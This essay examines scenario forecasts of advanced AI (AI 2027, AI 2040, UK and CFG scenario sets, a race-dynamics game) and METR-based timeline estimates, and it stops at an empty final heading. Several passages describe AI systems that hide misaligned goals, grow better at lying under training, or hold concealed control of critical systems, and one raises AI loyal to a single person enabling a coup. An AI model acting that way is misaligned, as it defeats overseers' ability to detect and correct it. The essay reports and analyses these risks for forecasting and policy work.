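# Scenario forecasting for advanced AI, and its use in plans to end the AI race without concentrating power

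## What a scenario forecast of AI is, and the two dangers at issue

A scenario forecast is a dated story, which its writers consider plausible, of how artificial intelligence (AI) and the world's response to it might unfold. It moves month by month or year by year and gives specific details, such as how large the data centres are, what the best systems can do, and how a president responds. The best-known examples come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a contest between AI companies could end in human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how governments could avoid both.

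The underlying question in both stories is whether anyone can end the race to superintelligence without leaving a small group in control of it. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task.

### Forecasts, recommendations and fiction

Most forecasters claim much less. They make point forecasts, which put a date or a probability on a single event, such as even odds that AI can do all of a programmer's work by a given year. A scenario has to get many things right, and Kokotajlo conceded to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that this makes it far less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole has only about an 11 per cent chance. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn of the conjunction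 fallacy, in which people tend to judge a vivid chain of events to be more likely than just one of those events.

Kokotajlo thinks a scenario is worth writing because the writing tests the idea behind it. Someone who turns a vague possibility into dated steps may find that every step makes sense, or that the plot has holes nobody can fix. Writing also raises new questions. While drafting his first scenario, in 2021, he had to decide how chatbots would come to describe themselves and their place in the world, a question he hadn't thought to ask until he reached that part of the story.

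A prescriptive scenario shows a recommended policy in operation and the consequences its writers predict. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the wider field, sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *AI 2027* is about what will happen, and its writers say it is not a recommendation. *AI 2040* is about how to reach a target, but it also includes predictions. In it, the AI Futures Project recommends an international deal, which it does not expect governments to adopt, and predicts the deal's effects. A reader who thinks the deal very unlikely can still ask whether those predictions are right.

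Many readers took *AI 2027* for science fiction, and Collier felt the same about parts of it. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and its leading company, "OpenBrain", is fictional. But a scenario forecast differs from a novel in how the writer reaches the ending. A novelist often knows the ending and arranges events to reach it. For *What 2026 looks like*, his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo wrote the most realistic 2022 he could, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued in that way. This procedure prevents some wishful plotting but not error, and he admitted in the text that at numerous points he had written something implausible because he could think of nothing better.

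### From nuclear war to AI

The method dates from the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He wanted to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn later defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points" (quoted in Aligica, *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*). He insisted that they were not predictions, and according to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, he saw no use for probabilities in them.

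Large companies took up the idea around 1970 and changed it. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, cared less about the sequence of steps than about the alternative worlds at the end of it. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that ordinary forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail in a major shift, when a company needs them most. He cited a range for world oil demand that a respected oil company forecast in 1978. By 1984, actual demand was far outside it.

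Shell's reputation for foreseeing the 1973 oil crisis did much to spread the method. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, treats that reputation as partly a myth. It also finds a second use for the scenarios: Shell's planners projected a future in which the world still needed large oil companies, and early versions reached British and American policymakers as a warning about OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Scenario writers usually have an aim, and *AI 2040* is open about its own. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen.

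Kokotajlo returned to Kahn's form, the sequence of events, but used it to predict the future, which Kahn had ruled out. His 2021 post, published more than a year before ChatGPT, ran year by year to 2026. Looking back with Collier, he counted among its successes the excitement over chatbots, the fight between the US and China over chips, and a shift from making models bigger to letting them work longer before they answer. He now thinks he was probably wrong to predict that a flood of AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate political territories. He also predicted that the chip shortage would end in 2024, but it did not.

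*AI 2027* repeated the procedure with more people. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The year in the title was the one the team thought most likely for the arrival of AI with general human ability. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. *AI 2040* has six authors. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project explains in its launch post that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without that decision.

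### Compute, alignment and research that speeds itself up

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI, and the calculations done on those chips. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ elementary calculations. In its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is building data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸ calculations, five hundred times as many. Governments can find compute more easily than any other part of AI. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters is in large data centres, which owners could declare to inspectors.

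Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. Training adjusts a huge network of numbers until its outputs score well, first at predicting text and then at carrying out tasks. A company can write down how it wants the system to behave and train towards that, but it cannot yet look inside the network to confirm that the training worked. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. *AI 2027* illustrates why this is hard. As training goes on, researchers catch the system in fewer and fewer lies, but they cannot tell from these results whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

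AI research is mental work too, so AI can do some of it. Progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better algorithms, which turn compute into ability more efficiently. *AI 2027* attributes about half of progress to algorithms and describes AI's effect on this half with a multiplier, *m*. With AI's help, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in *m* weeks without it. At *m* = 1.5, algorithmic progress is 50% faster. At *m* = 100, if the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability used to halve every year, it would halve every 3.65 days.

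That could not go on for long. If ordinary science would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, the faster research would reach them after 18 to 37 days. By then the cost would have halved five to ten times, making it 32 to 1,024 times lower.

Better AI then does the next round of research, and so on. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is a very fast takeoff in which AI systems improve AI. People disagree about how fast takeoff could be, because experiments need chips and time no matter how fast the researchers work. Even in *AI 2027*, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best programmers, each running at thirty times human speed, makes algorithmic progress only four times faster.

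In late 2026 some of this is already under way. There are now AI assistants that use a computer by themselves and work for long periods, and far more people talk to chatbots than the hundreds of millions Kokotajlo had predicted for this year. In July he complained to Rodriguez and Cox that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be better for the world if they automated those last. His median date for the full automation of AI research was then the end of 2028. He also observed that people have repeatedly named barriers that would stop the current approach, and that each had been overcome within a couple of years. The best remaining candidate for such a barrier is that AI systems need far more data than people do to learn something. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate data in bulk.

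### Too little time

In the AI race, companies and states are hurrying to build superintelligence because each fears that another will get there first. A developer that pauses to check its system falls behind one that doesn't. This pressure undermines work to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own goals in ways people can no longer correct.

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing them. Kokotajlo's main argument to Rodriguez and Cox is that this method breaks down once an AI system is clever enough to understand its own situation. If it has ended up with the wrong goals, it may hide them until it no longer has a reason to, so the most serious failures could be ones that no test reveals. He adds that developing superintelligence may involve several changes to the basic design and many training runs, and that a careful developer would sometimes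 have to stop and start again. Safety measures also add expense, as seat belts and airbags do to a car, and they take time.

Kokotajlo can only guess how much time is needed. He thinks a few months would probably not be enough, and he doubts that human researchers alone would manage it in a decade, although a vast number of trustworthy AI researchers at human level might do it in a few years. He offers no calculation for these estimates and grants that views vary widely. But the worry requires only that proper checks take longer than the leader can wait without losing its lead, and in *AI 2027* the leader's rivals are three to nine months behind.

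### Too much power

Even if alignment works and the system does what its makers intend, AI could still concentrate power if those makers are only a handful of people. Concentration of power means that a few people, a company or a government gain lasting, unchecked power through their control of AI. The AI Futures Project imagines a tiny group, possibly one person, controlling the world's only superintelligences for some months and choosing among plans, some of which amount to taking over the world.

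The same writers expect whoever wins the race to have only a small lead, but even a small lead can matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. When research runs at ten times its normal speed, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress.

Kokotajlo thinks the usual comparison of superintelligence to nuclear weapons fails here, because a president cannot do much with a nuclear arsenal against domestic opponents, whereas superintelligence would be effective in every kind of contest, including political struggles at home. The citizens of the winning country would therefore have their own reasons to fear the victory. Other research groups share this worry. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists global tyranny under a single unconstrained actor alongside loss of control to a rogue superintelligence, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against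 the common view that the outcome depends entirely on whether alignment succeeds.

### The dilemma

The obvious remedy for each danger makes the other worse. To stop a race, someone must be able to see what every serious developer is doing and order any of them to halt. A world agency or one dominant government project could do that, but it would then hold the kind of concentrated power that people fear. Power stays dispersed if many developers have roughly equal systems, preferably in several countries, but competition among them creates a race.

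*Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, uses this division as one of its two main variables, with either a single actor dominating advanced AI or several competing. It describes the same trade-off in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models help prevent concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse.

One strong government cannot solve the problem alone either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes how the US government in the *AI 2040* story realises that it has no control over the situation while the race continues, and so makes a deal with China.

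The AI Futures Project hopes to achieve the slowdown without a central authority. Under its plan, each country regulates its own companies, there is no global regulator, and every party can verify that the others comply. Developers publish their research so that companies further back can catch up while the leaders hold off. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that slowness and openness would spread AI among many companies and countries more or less by themselves. The plan depends heavily on verification, and it also assumes that governments able to monitor every large data centre will not use that access for their own ends. The project's team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

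## Choosing a form: one story, several scenarios or a game

People can think through the future of AI in detail by writing one story, writing several contrasting ones, or running a game in which participants play the governments and companies. A single story, such as *AI 2027*, is good for finding the steps that a vague claim leaves out, but it follows only one of many possible paths.

### A set for British civil servants

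Writers of contrasting scenarios start from questions nobody can yet answer. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six, which it calls "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have the best systems, how secure the systems are, how much people use them, how many workers they replace, and how far countries cooperate. Each scenario has a different combination of scores, from 1 to 5, for these uncertainties in 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026.

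Even a few uncertainties produce too many futures to write up. In 2023 the Office developed its first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts. It started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In 2026 the Office made job losses a separate uncertainty, rewrote all the scenarios, and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

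| Scenario | The best AI by 2030 | Control and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | The US keeps a narrow lead, and safeguards contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Allies share safety standards but struggle to confirm who complies |
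| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Systems are mostly safe, but profits go largely overseas and the UK depends more on the US |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | The US controls access, China is close behind, and AI systems with concealed goals have significant control over critical systems |

The Office left out any action by the UK government so that a department can test its own policy in each scenario. Suppose a department wants to retrain displaced workers and pay for it by taxing AI profits. Few people would need the scheme in Slow Burn. A great many would need it in Transformation Economy, but most of the profits would be abroad.

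Slow Burn and Open Frontier are useful to compare because both score 1 for capability. Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores 5 and 2. The writers evidently find it plausible that spreading AI widely would make it much less safe, even if the AI is fairly weak. But they built this judgement into the scenarios, so the scores aren't evidence that the trade-off is real.

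The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities and says that the future may mix elements of all five scenarios. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030 while cheaper models spread, and it expects competition between the US and China to continue. It warns that without government intervention, AI could do serious and possibly existential harm, and that some of the serious risks don't require dramatically better AI. It mainly advises departments to use the scenarios as a common baseline, test their policies against each, and plan for shocks.

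### Ten endings from a European think tank

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) finished a similar set of scenarios, *The future of AI*, in April 2025. The five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether there is one dominant developer or several. Each scenario splits into two endings.

To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI. It set aside factors that mostly act through another, such as a public backlash, and factors that mostly result from another, such as job losses. It turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make AI research as a whole at least three times faster, and another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed a binding limit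 on AI development. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team examined pairs and triplets of answers, threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. It then asked 20 outside experts to criticise the draft scenarios.

The futures CFG left out include those in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says that it doesn't consider these futures unlikely, but that misuse is more relevant to policy. Focusing on misuse is a reasonable way to prepare for trouble, but open-weight models are also one of the main ways to prevent a few actors from controlling AI. A reader who sees only the bad outcomes could easily conclude that openness always ends badly.

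The two endings of Plateau differ in whether one training run succeeds. In both, progress has stalled by late 2026, and the fictional company FrontierAI gambles on a run with five times the compute of any public model. In "A bright winter" the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and ordinary tool. In "Decentralised mayhem" the run succeeds. Four months later another company has an open-weight model that is about as good, and in December 2027 a research collective breaks that model's safeguards. After a wave of automated hacking, the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Small companies have to pay the makers of closed models for protection, and AI becomes more centralised again.

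Scenarios like these go out of date quickly. The stall in AI progress, for example, has not happened. The Government Office for Science, citing the evaluation group METR, reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

Diplomacy is the scenario closest to the deal in *AI 2040*. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows the growth of training compute. In one ending, "Licensed Utopia", development continues in a slow, controlled way, and in the other, "Unstable Pause", competition drives developers back to building larger models.

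The Centre for Future Generations draws three main recommendations from the whole set. Governments need more technical experts throughout their institutions. They need to revise rules much faster than the EU can with its AI Act, which took more than three years to pass. And they should pair scenarios with numerical forecasts. This advice suits all ten endings partly because it is so general. A government could follow all of it and still not know whether to sign a treaty with China.

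The think tank CFG is more specific about the obstacles to such a treaty. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the chips inside are doing, so each side would struggle to check on the other. CFG suspects that real cooperation may become possible only after an incident serious enough to force leaders to act. It also worries that developers could make a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single person, which could allow a coup even in an established democracy.

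### A game about the race

In a role-playing game, nobody writes the plot in advance. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues helped to create one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, and report on it in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two others play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policies, which it words itself, and decides which AI research to pursue, including safety research. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and can keep their own secret.

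A facilitator then works out the results and tracks each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to determine whether it is safe.

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously while putting most of their own effort into more capable AI, then hurried to add safety work near the end. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait, but no team ever chose to wait out of concern for safety. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

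Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Still, the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals, and a pause before AI reached general human ability often helped. Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years, and signed treaties with rigorous verification, though the ending typically still depended on a roll of the dice.

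The results are less comforting about concentration of power. Cooperation usually came about when a government took over its AI companies or went into partnership with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially with an international agreement behind it, gave teams the best chance of success. Nationalisation can end a race, but it does so by giving the state control of AI. The facilitators also came to see guarantees of each country's autonomy as critical, because a government that expects a rival's AI to dominate it has a reason to attack first. Such guarantees would not protect citizens whose own government controls the AI.

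The evidence from the 43 games is limited because it consists of the reflections of three facilitators, who had written reports on only 17 of them. They also helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they shared lessons along the way. They acknowledge that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Many players came from circles already interested in AI risk. Most were European or American and felt less comfortable playing China, so the finding that Chinese teams took safety at least as seriously as American ones is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would behave.

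Some findings also follow from the rules. The designers arranged the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, although real progress turned out closer to the game than to their expectations. The final turn may also distort behaviour. Teams often reached the most advanced AI only on that turn, when players can gamble freely because they have no later turns to protect, whereas real leaders would have to live with the result. I would partly discount the finding that nobody waited for this reason, but not entirely, because many of those players knew about the danger and had spent the game arguing for safety.

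### Why a detailed story feels likely

Detail makes a single story useful but also misleading, because each uncertain step lowers the chance that the whole story happens. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. At 90 per cent per step, the chance is still only 35 per cent, and even odds would require about 93 per cent per step.

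The steps of a good story are rarely independent, though. Fast progress in AI might make several later events more likely at once. The whole story would then be more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests, but never more likely than its least likely step.

People often break even this last rule when they rely on intuition. In experiments from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy. Participants then ranked statements about her by probability. Between 80 and 90 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and the longer statement sounds more like Linda.

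Perhaps some participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Another experiment, with professional forecasters, avoids this problem. One group estimated the chance that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. A separate group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher average probability. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so the first group had no reason to think its statement excluded an invasion.

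Neither experiment used a long scenario about AI, so neither measures how much readers of *AI 2027* overestimate its chances. The effect is also hard to correct for. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong points out, under *conjunction fallacy*, that when people give the detailed story a higher probability than the plain one, at least one estimate must be wrong, but this doesn't show which. The forecasters may have overestimated the probability of the story about Poland, or the story may have included a cause that the other group overlooked, in which case the plain estimate was too low.

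Scenario writers hope for the second effect, since they want readers to notice routes to an outcome that they had missed. A sensible reader can add the scenario's route to their list, then estimate the probability of the outcome across all routes, including those nobody has written up.

Contrasting scenarios should make any one story less persuasive, because readers can compare it with the others. But five stories cover only a small part of what could happen. Neither the Government Office for Science nor the Centre for Future Generations attaches probabilities to its scenarios, and some readers will probably treat them as equally likely, which neither organisation claims.

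### Using forecasts to choose scenarios

Forecasts can help planners choose which scenarios to prepare for, even when nobody trusts the exact dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models of compute and extrapolations of past trends for RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They rate trends in compute and investment as fairly robust signals, and predictions of a specific date as weak ones. AGI has not arrived, so nobody yet has a track record of predicting it. They also cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

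Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose AI scenarios the same way. The researchers also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because a 20 per cent chance of some event is of little use to a minister who doesn't know whether a particular decision would raise or lower it. Finally, they want governments to agree in advance on what would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks.

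This is good advice, but planners still need probabilities. They have to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on each scenario, and "plausible" covers everything from an even chance to a remote possibility. The review synthesizes other people's work and contains no new data. Language models wrote most of its prose. The researchers checked it and corrected errors, including references to papers that did not exist.

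Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that chip companies felt they had to meet. Optimistic forecasts of AGI can bring it closer by attracting money and talent. By the same logic, a vivid story about a race between the United States and China might help persuade both governments that they are in one.

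The forms also work well together. The AI Futures Project ran its tabletop exercises before it finished *AI 2027*, and players can supply moves that a writer might not think of. In *Intelligence Rising*, for instance, the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. A writer can work out the consequences of such a move in a story. Writers can also test a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it succeeds, which is called scenario scrutiny. Contrasting scenarios help check whether the policy would still work if AI progress were much slower or faster.

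Agreement between these exercises is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because they share people and assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, and used compute projections from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own. The RAND reviewers thank Kokotajlo for his feedback. Assumptions about timing are especially important. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in RAND's 2024 exercises recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

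## Estimating when advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves

A scenario writer needs to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research and how fast it will improve afterwards. Expert surveys give little help with the date. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. The AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate from measurements, and the best known of these come from METR.

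### Extrapolating time horizons

METR staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail at tasks that take days. For each model, METR therefore fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve can be written as

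p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, since it may finish in minutes. It also fails half the tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but only 25 minutes if it had to succeed 80 per cent of the time, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, on LessWrong.

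In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a full working year of 2,000 hours. That is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings, and 6.2 × 3.6 is about 22 months. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

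| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling every 3.6 months | 6.2 | 22 | Autumn 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 6.2 | 17 | Spring 2028 |
| One doubling every seven months | 6.2 | 43 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.6 months, but the true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter | 7.4 | 27 | Early 2029 |
| 3.6 months, but the model must succeed 80% of the time | 8.7 | 31 | Mid-2029 |

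The last row assumes that the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is as wide as it was for GPT-5.

Until 2025, the long-run doubling time was roughly seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days. The doubling time has been shrinking, though this could reflect a temporary burst of spending on one kind of training. Those who expect it to keep shrinking argue that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

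The trend's starting point is less certain than its growth rate, but it affects the forecast date less. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, which would move the forecast date by about four months. METR (2026) had earlier fixed a modelling mistake that made recent horizons look too long, lowering them by up to 20 per cent. An error of that size moves the forecast date by about five weeks.

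Comparing METR's estimates over time can be misleading. METR added harder tasks between February and November 2026, and its February estimate was very rough, so the best model's apparent rise from a horizon of about 12 hours to 27 hours, little more than one doubling in nine months, should be read with caution. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the February estimate's 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered this much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original prediction, although the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

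### Why a long horizon isn't automated research

An AI system could have a year-long horizon and still be unable to run a research programme. METR's horizon tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error. A researcher also has to decide what is worth working on, and it may take months to find out whether the decision was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested some of this judgement too. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that it may not have sped up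 on work that is harder to check.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts suggest.

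Naam lists several replies. One is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. If 15 per cent of tasks at every length are impossible, a model has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, that would make the measured horizon about five and a half times shorter. A sixfold gap with OpenAI's data would still remain. A constant share of impossible tasks also wouldn't slow the horizon's growth, though growth might look slow if employees gave better models harder work. Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam can't rule this out, because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

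The AI Futures Project wants to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, instead of horizons.

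In their simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. But the current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR believes its result is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by a year.

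### What a research multiplier means

Forecasters describe what happens next using the multiplier *m* from *AI 2027*, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. At *m* = 5, a year of research produces five years of algorithmic progress. If better algorithms would normally make training three times more efficient in a year, they would make it 3⁵, or 243, times more efficient in that year.

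At *m* = 5, overall progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress, because the supply of chips doesn't also grow five times faster. If algorithms and compute each account for half of progress, one year brings three years' worth of overall progress (half of five plus half of one).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's AI is now improving at about twice its earlier rate. If AI is responsible for that, algorithmic progress must be roughly two to three times faster. In a simple model where researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so this speedup would require four to nine times as much research labour.

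Cotra raises this estimate to about ten, because the company has already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up from its internal models, which is close to her estimate, though people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. She compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would accomplish less, since they would get in each other's way.

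### When software progress feeds on itself

Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. This loop speeds up only if each improvement adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Suppose that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the AI workforce. In the square-root model, research then goes 1.41 times as fast. If the next doubling is 20 per cent harder, so that it would take 20 per cent longer at the same pace of research, it actually takes 85 per cent as long as the last one (1.2 ÷ 1.41). If the first doubling takes four months and the pattern continues, all the later doublings before the software approaches physical limits fit into about two more years. But if each doubling is 60 per cent harder, each takes 13 per cent longer than the one before.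 Progress then slows, and again depends on more chips and staff.

These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has reliable values for the real ones, so forecasters who look at the same company can disagree completely about whether an intelligence explosion will follow. Critics who expect diminishing returns think the difficulty of finding new ideas will grow faster than AI labour can. Cotra accepts that this effect is strong. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide an ever-larger uplift just to keep progress at twice its former pace.

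Chips could also restrict research more than the square-root model assumes. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, researchers who think instantly would only double its pace. One reply is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. Another is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste and estimates that a top researcher has about four times as much of it as a median one. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But the tasks had verifiable answers, and METR's failed evaluation designs are a reason not to read too much into the results.

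METR's direct evidence also favours the faster view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. A bottleneck that only appears at *m* = 10 might also go undetected at *m* = 3.

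Takeoff could be quick even if the loop never becomes explosive. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from speeding up research slightly to fully replacing researchers within a few years, under a wide range of assumptions, because partial automation already speeds up the rest. Since August, the AI Futures Project's own model has included the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes the very fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead also added a one-in-four chance that some unforeseen series of steps will make takeoff last at least six months.

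### The forecasts since *AI 2027*

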